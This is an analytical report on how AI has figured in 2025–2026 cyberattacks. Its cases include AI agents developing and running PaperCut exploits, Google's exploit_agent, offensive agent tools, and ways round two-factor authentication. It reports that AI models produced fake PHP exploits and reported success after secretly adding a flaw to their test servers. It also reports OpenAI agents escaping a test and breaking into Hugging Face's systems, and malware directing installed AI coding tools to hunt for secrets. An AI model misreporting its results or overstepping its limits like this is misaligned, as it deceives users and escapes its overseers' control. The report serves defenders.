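This case has the strongest evidence for AI's role of any here. GreyNoise could follow the attacker's work step by step, and it published server addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can check. The security company Blackpoint separately recovered files from a directory the attacker had left exposed. SC Media reported that these files included software for coordinating agents and carrying their memory from one run to the next. Both companies say that AI developed and tested the exploits and carried out the attacks.

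It is harder to establish how much of the exploit the model invented. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* mentions a module for Metasploit, a popular testing tool, that can exploit the same two flaws. If similar code was already public on 31 August, the agents may have adapted it.

The flaws were N-days by the time of the AI-run wave, but not every victim could patch them. Huntress, another security company, found that 47% of the roughly 2,500 installations it tracked were on version 23 or older, for which no patch existed at the end of August. Their owners had to upgrade to a newer version or cut off access from the internet. A second factor on PaperCut's login would not have helped them, because the flaws let attackers skip the login. The exploit in the May case was much less dangerous because attackers needed a valid password first.

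### The PHP flaws and the exploits that did not work

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The flaws could let an attacker crash a site, read its memory or, in some set-ups, take control of the server without logging in. Both received a CVSS severity score of 9.2. The researchers were building on a similar bug first found in 2004. The consultant Daniel Card said in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that they "used an AI model to help, but a human decided where to look". The flaws are real, but this account of how the researchers and the model divided the work is only asserted.

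PHP's developers had planned a coordinated release. The details leaked two days early and one company shipped its patch ahead of time, so the developers rushed out the fix on 21 October. Some organisations, including London's Metropolitan Police, took websites offline as a precaution.

Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online immediately after the PHP vulnerability was announced. About ten hours after the announcement, the blogger Elias Taylor put the number in the thousands. Taylor pointed out in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* (2026) that none of them worked against an ordinary PHP installation. Some did work in the test environments that came with them, but only because the model that wrote the exploit had also added a separate, serious flaw to the test server. The people who published these exploits had apparently believed the model's report of success.

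Two days later, Greig (2026) reported a similar result in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. Dozens of experts told him that no attack had succeeded so far and that most published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. ITPro wrote that somebody had published a working exploit before the patch. Both accounts could be true if that exploit worked only in a laboratory.

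About three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Card warned that earlier break-ins might still come to light.

The attackers' use of these flaws is a borderline case of zero-day exploitation. Amazon's researchers dated the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patch. Google counts a flaw as a zero-day only if it was exploited before the patch, but its rule doesn't specify whether failed attempts count. The flaws were not in any login process, so no second factor was involved.

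Google attributed the useless exploits to language models, a reasonable inference given the volume and speed. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how fake exploits were already a nuisance before October. By mid-August, Peterson's team at VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups. That was 87% of its total for all of 2025, a pace about 40% higher. The most common reason for rejecting a code repository was that it contained no exploit, and often only a polished AI-written description.

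These exploits make it harder to assume the May script works, because Google published no test of it. The comparison is limited because memory errors like the PHP flaws are harder to exploit than a faulty login rule, but someone still has to run a script to find out whether it works.

### exploit_agent

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group claimed for the first time that attackers were using AI without human involvement. Its analysts had found an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several language models, some on local machines. The system monitored popular web applications for patch announcements. When one appeared, it compared the code before and after the patch, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it.

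Google described this as automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", but "discovery" is easily misread. The software's developers had already found and fixed each flaw, making it an N-day, and the system rediscovered it from the fix. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* was unusual in explaining this.

According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, language models are well suited to working on patched flaws because an attacker can give them a small set of material, such as the code before and after the patch, the release notes and published research.

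Google observed AI's role in exploit_agent because it had the system and its settings. A Russian comment in a configuration file labelled the language model keys as "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". The word "pilot" suggests the operator was still trying out exploit_agent.

The evidence that its exploits worked on victims is much weaker. The server held stolen data, and Google's information about victims pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. But the server also held scripts for guessing passwords by brute force, planting back doors on websites and removing those of rival attackers, so any of the thefts could have begun with a guessed password. Google did not name the victims or say how many there were, and NDTV noted that Google had not tied any stolen data to an exploit the system had made. Until someone publishes logs matching a generated exploit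 to a break-in at a particular site, the evidence shows only that the tool existed and that its operator had victims.

Google's post announcing the report, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, was less cautious than the report itself and moved straight from the threat to the company's defence products. In the report, Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Both can be true if "autonomous" means writing and launching an exploit in the headline, and a complete intrusion from the first scan to the theft in the forecast. The same ambiguity affects September's finding that no fully autonomous pipeline was in use. The PaperCut agents had launched their campaign a week before Google published that finding, but whether the campaign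 was fully autonomous depends on how one treats a few human interruptions.

Hultquist said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

### ARTEX and the FBI alert

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems with permission, and programmers have built open-source AI agents to do some of that work. Criminals and spies now use the same agents. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. South Korean financial institutions were among the victims, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

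Google saw attackers use several similar tools. One, CAIRN, was used in intrusions aimed at the American aerospace industry, and another attacker used a platform based on PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia between late August and early October. Google's analysts found that these tools can exploit simple flaws and adjust when an attempt fails, but that the intrusions still relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. Neither the FBI's warning, as reported, nor Google's description of the tools includes a zero-day or a flaw in a second-factor check.

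For now, the tools work quickly but not stealthily, and they leave recognisable traffic and code. This helps investigators observe AI's role directly, but the known cases, like those identified by code style, therefore overrepresent careless attackers.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No criminal directed them, so the incident is evidence of what agents can do but not an example of criminals using them.

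### Does the rise in zero-days show AI at work?

Google counted an average of eight zero-day exploits a month in 2025. In 2026 the average rose to 11, and August had 22. NTN24 reported that Google considered the rise before August marginal.

Chance is a poor explanation for August's 22 zero-days. If zero-days turned up independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. But they are not independent, because attackers often combine several flaws in one attack. A few such combinations can double a monthly total without doubling the number of attackers. The two PaperCut flaws, for example, would account for two of the 22 if Google counts each flaw separately.

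The count can also rise without attackers using more zero-days, because it depends on how hard people look. Monthly disclosures of all flaws roughly doubled between January and August, partly because defenders were using AI to find them. Each newly disclosed flaw gives investigators something to search for in old logs, and some of those searches uncover attacks from before the patch.

AI might even have caused the rise without writing any exploits. Attackers with unused zero-days know that defenders may soon use AI to find and fix the same flaws, so they have a reason to use their zero-days before then. This would produce the same rise, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

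Attackers may also be finding more zero-days with AI, as Google believes they did in the May case. The published totals can't separate these explanations because they don't record how each flaw was found. It would help to know for how many of August's 22 exploits investigators had prompts, agent logs or at least suspicious code. One month is also too short to establish a trend, but the totals for the rest of 2026 should show whether August was the start of one.

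### Zero-days and second factors, case by case

| Case | AI's part | Basis for AI's role | Zero-day? | Second factor? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL, 2025 | Supplied commands to malware | Observed, in the malware | None reported | None reported | Live attacks on Ukraine |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Did 80 to 90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate | Observed, in Anthropic's records | No, known flaws | None reported | Break-ins, by Anthropic's account |
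| 2FA exploit, May 2026 | Helped with the script and perhaps the discovery | Inferred, from the code | Yes, by Google's account | Yes, after a valid password | No known victim |
| PaperCut, first wave | None reported | None | Yes, two flaws | Irrelevant, the flaws skip the login | Break-ins that led to the patch |
| PaperCut, second wave | Developed exploits and ran the attacks | Observed, in the attacker's files | No | Irrelevant, the flaws skip the login | 395 identified organisations |
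| PHP flaws, October 2026 | Helped researchers find the flaws | Asserted | Attempts before the patch, by Amazon's account | No | A handful of break-ins |
| ARTEX and similar tools | Ran parts of intrusions | Observed, by Google's account | None reported | None reported | Victims in many sectors |
| exploit_agent | Compared patches, wrote and ran exploits | Observed, on the attacker's server | No | None reported | Stolen data, cause unclear |

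The May case is the only one in the table that involves AI, a zero-day and two-factor authentication, and the only one in which investigators had to infer AI's role in an attacker's work from code. In the cases where they could observe attackers using AI to work on exploits, others had already disclosed the flaws.

That pattern is a weak reason for caution about the claim that AI found the May flaw. If criminals were routinely using models to find zero-days, one might expect an exposed server to have revealed it by now, as exposed servers have revealed much else. But an attacker with a valuable zero-day has more reason to be careful than one racing to exploit a flaw revealed by a public patch, and a search for zero-days can run on a private computer that never connects to a victim's network.

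A simpler explanation for why second factors rarely appear in the table is that attackers who can skip the login or steal a session don't need a flaw in the code that checks the second factor.

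## Attacks on two-factor authentication that need no software flaw

Incident responders' figures for 2025 and 2026 show how often attackers got in through a person instead of a program. The Mandiant figures below come from *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The Microsoft figures come from the company's yearly threat review, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026).

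| How the attacker got in | Mandiant, 2025 | Microsoft, July 2024 to June 2025 | Microsoft, July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software | 32% | 15% | 24% |
| Phishing | 17% (11% by voice, 6% by email) | 7% | 23% |
| Other social engineering | – | 15% | 7% |

By Microsoft's count, phishing more than tripled, but phishing and other social engineering together rose only from 22% to 30%. Microsoft's 2025 review gave the combined figure for the earlier year as 28%, not 22%. The company has probably changed how it sorts cases, so the real rise may be small. Mandiant saw email phishing fall from 14% in 2024 to 6% in 2025. The two firms have different customers and count different periods, so both trends could be right.

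These percentages don't measure how many victims had a second factor. Mandiant wrote that interactive social engineering "frequently bypasses traditional MFA" (multi-factor authentication, a broader term that includes 2FA), which is a judgement rather than a count.

Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) put the share of identity-based attacks that MFA can block at over 99%. That figure could be accurate even if many attacks designed to get past a second factor succeed, because such attacks are a small share of the total. More than 97% of the identity attacks Microsoft sees are password attacks, according to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*, and SOCRadar, a security company, put stolen session tokens, relay sites and similar methods together at under 3%. If an organisation faces 970 attempts to guess passwords and 30 attacks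 of the other kinds, a second factor that stops every guess and 20 of the other 30 has blocked 99% of the attacks, but a third of those designed to get past it have succeeded.

### Phishing sites that relay codes

Once a relay site has logged in to the real service as the victim, it keeps the session token the service returns. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes such a campaign from 14 to 16 April 2026, in which the attackers disguised their emails as notices about a code of conduct.

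Criminals can rent relay kits. Tycoon2FA, which appeared in August 2023, became one of the most widespread, according to Microsoft. SC Media reported that it partly recovered from a global takedown effort by moving to different hosting and web addresses. Criminals therefore had working relay kits without help from a language model, and AI is more useful to them for choosing victims and writing to them than for building the kits.

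The best evidence for this comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which saw a group it calls UNC6418 use Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards, it saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused mostly on Ukraine and defence. Google observed both the prompts and the attack, so AI's part in the targeting is well supported, though the public has to rely on Google's account. Google did not report that any victim gave up a second factor. In the same report, it described groups from Iran and North Korea using Gemini to research targets and invent believable identities, but it had not seen state-backed groups gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI.

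AI's part in building phishing pages is less certain. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a campaign that "likely used AI-generated code" to hide its purpose from filters, which is an inference from code, as in the May case. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026), a summary of incident investigations, describes a phishing page made with a commercial website builder that has AI features. The investigators noted that a few prompts would be enough to make such a page. That shows how easy the work has become, but this attacker may not have used any prompts.

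These are all companies' accounts of attacks they investigated, not controlled studies. To measure what AI adds, researchers would have to send AI-written and human-written messages to randomly chosen groups of consenting staff, then count how many people in each group completed a login on the fake site. Counting clicks would not be enough, because a person who clicks may still refuse to enter a code.

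Without such a comparison, the rise in Microsoft's phishing figure is weak evidence of AI's effect. Infosecurity Magazine calls generative AI "likely partly" responsible, which is an inference from timing. Criminals had the same tools in 2025, when Mandiant saw email phishing fall. Phishing volumes also rise sharply for other reasons. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that email phishing jumped at the end of the third quarter of 2026 while phishing through QR codes declined.

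### Device sign-in codes

Typing a password on a television or printer is awkward, so many services let the device show a short code instead. The owner enters the code on the service's website from a phone or computer, and the service signs the device in.

In device-code phishing, the attacker starts a sign-in that uses a device code and persuades the victim to enter the code on the genuine website. The victim may also pass a genuine second-factor check, but the resulting session belongs to the attacker. The software works as designed, but the service cannot detect that different people requested and entered the code.

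In April 2026, Microsoft described a widespread campaign of this type against company accounts and linked it to EvilTokens, a phishing kit for rent. The attackers compromised many accounts, then concentrated on people with financial or executive roles. Microsoft said AI wrote emails suited to each victim's job, such as invoices or requests for proposals. It published no prompts or other records from a model, so the use of AI is only asserted.

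Microsoft also called the campaign's infrastructure "AI-driven", but much of what it described was ordinary automation. Scripts kept the short-lived codes from expiring before victims saw them and checked whether each victim had finished signing in. Microsoft attributed the campaign's higher success rate to this automation, not to the emails. Automation was therefore demonstrably part of the attack, but a language model's contribution has not been measured.

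The main defence is to switch off device-code sign-in wherever an organisation doesn't need it. Microsoft also recommends temporarily disabling a compromised account, because cancelling its sessions in the usual way can leave the attacker with access for up to an hour.

### Push requests and help desks

A simple script can send repeated push requests, so a language model has little to add, except perhaps a convincing message telling the user to approve. The incident figures above don't separate this method from other social engineering. The number-copying that NIST requires defends against repeated requests, as does replacing push approval with a security key.

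Mandiant is more concerned about help desks, and advises companies to train help-desk staff to recognise unauthorised requests to reset a second factor. A caller who obtains a reset doesn't have to defeat the old factor, because the help desk registers a new one. Mandiant also warns that automated defences are less effective against live conversation than against email. A filter can scan and quarantine an email before anyone reads it, which isn't possible in the same way with a phone call.

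An attacker calling a help desk could use voice cloning to imitate the employee whose account they want. There is much less evidence that criminals have done this to get past a second factor than that the technology works. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspected AI voice cloning in Operation Overload, a pro-Russian propaganda campaign that imitated journalists, but that campaign aimed to mislead an audience, not a help desk. Microsoft made a broader claim about people who fake an identity, for example in job interviews. According to Help Net Security, it wrote that AI fixes their forged documents, awkward writing, accents and missing online history "simultaneously", but for help-desk calls this is only asserted.

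Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", because the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Microsoft (2026), in a summary of its yearly review, said that the volume of attacks directed by AI from start to finish was low and that humans still meaningfully directed most complex intrusions.

### Stolen sessions and access tokens

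Malware can steal the session secrets in a user's browser, as well as the access tokens or API keys that programs use to connect to one another. No person is present during these connections to answer a push request, so whoever holds a token or key can usually use it without a second factor.

AI's role is easier to establish here because the malware contains its instructions to a model. In August 2025, malware called s1ngularity spread through tampered software packages, looked for AI coding tools already installed on the victim's computer, and instructed them to search it for secrets. About 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files leaked from 225 victims, according to Help Net Security. Google Cloud describes QUIETVAULT, malware Google saw in real operations, which also uses AI tools on the victim's computer and steals tokens for the programming services GitHub and NPM. The two names may refer to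 the same malware, so they shouldn't count as two independent cases.

In both accounts, AI picks out the useful files. The malware demonstrably does this, since analysts can read its code. It is unknown how much more it finds this way than an ordinary search for files with telltale names would.

Microsoft's responders found that attackers went on to collect more credentials in 52.2% of the intrusions that began with a valid account. InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026) describes a common route in Microsoft's cases, in which an attacker takes over an employee's account, finds API keys there and uses them to gain wider access. Mandiant has also seen intruders exploit badly configured identity systems to create administrator accounts exempt from MFA.

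### PROMPTSPY and the phone's lock screen

PROMPTSPY is Android malware that Google examined in its May report. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini returns the taps and swipes to make next. The malware can also record the owner's PIN or lock pattern and replay it to get back into the phone.

Replaying a recorded lock-screen PIN is easy to confuse with a 2FA bypass, because Google listed the replay among the malware's "AI-enabled capabilities" and called the recorded data "biometric", although a PIN is something a person knows. The phone itself checks the PIN to protect the device, while an online second factor protects an account and is checked by the service's server, so replaying the PIN doesn't make any server skip a check.

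PROMPTSPY could help an attacker get into online accounts. Many people receive codes or approve logins on their phones, so someone who controls an unlocked phone may be able to use its owner's second factor. Google did not report that PROMPTSPY had been used this way, or that it had any victims. Analysis of the malware showed that it can control a phone, and the danger to online accounts is a reasonable inference. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store and disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets.

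### Harvested credentials and the May flaw

Google's September report describes two larger cases of AI-assisted theft. In one, which took less than six hours, a criminal who was probably after money had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to attack others, according to Help Net Security. The criminal gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions. Agents then searched for vulnerable systems, fixed errors, changed the internet addresses they worked from and collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

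Mandiant investigated the case, so it observed AI's part directly, and Google quoted its findings on the agents' instructions. But Google did not say how many of the credentials worked, how many were passwords, or whether any belonged to accounts with a second factor. The speed is impressive, but the case provides no evidence that an agent defeated 2FA.

The other case is an exposed server running a system called Recon, which organised and tested more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. Files on the server contained instructions and stored knowledge for AI agents, which is good evidence that the operator used agents. One careless company can leak hundreds of secrets, so the total doesn't show how many victims there were. It also doesn't show how many of the secrets the agents found, since some could have come from other sources.

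The May exploit needed a valid password, so its reach depended on how many passwords the criminals already had. Suppose 10,000 copies of the administration tool are open to the internet and criminals know a working administrator's password for 200 of them. If 50 of those 200 accounts have 2FA switched on, the criminals can enter the other 150 with the password alone, and the exploit gets them into the 50. However well the exploit is written, they need more passwords to enter any of the remaining 9,800 copies.

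The exploit would also add little against someone who had just fallen for a relay site, because the relay already gives the attacker a session. It would be most useful to an attacker who got passwords from old breaches, infected computers or guessing, when there is no victim to supply a code.

Nothing connects Google's two credential cases to the criminals in May, and API keys for cloud services would not give access to an administrator's account on a separate tool. The cases only make it more plausible that criminals could gather passwords in bulk.

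### What passkeys stop

Microsoft (2026) lists passkeys and other phishing-resistant factors among the best safeguards against attacks. A passkey won't sign a login for the wrong web address, however convincing the phishing page or email, so better-written lures matter much less to an organisation that uses passkeys. This protection works only if the service stops accepting weaker methods, because an attacker can otherwise ask the victim for one of those.

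A passkey doesn't stop device-code phishing by itself. The victim is on the genuine website, so the device recognises the address and signs.

A security key also can't protect an account if an attacker steals a session, persuades the help desk to replace the key, or logs in to a server that skips the check. A server with a hardcoded exception opens the session without requiring a signature, so the attacker doesn't need to forge one.

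However, the protection a passkey gives depends on how the service uses it. If the passkey is the second step after a password, a flaw like the one in May would let in anyone with the password. If the passkey replaces the password, there is no password to steal, and an attacker who can skip only the second step would still need the passkey. A flaw that skips the whole login would defeat both arrangements.

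Administrators cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported, but they can limit who reaches the login page. Mandiant recommends strictly isolating web servers that face the internet. If an administration tool could be reached only from a company's own network, most criminals with stolen passwords could not get to it, though an intruder already inside the network could. A separate system can also check for sessions that open with no record of a second factor on accounts that require one. It has to keep its own list of those accounts, because a server that wrongly applies an exception will not report the error.
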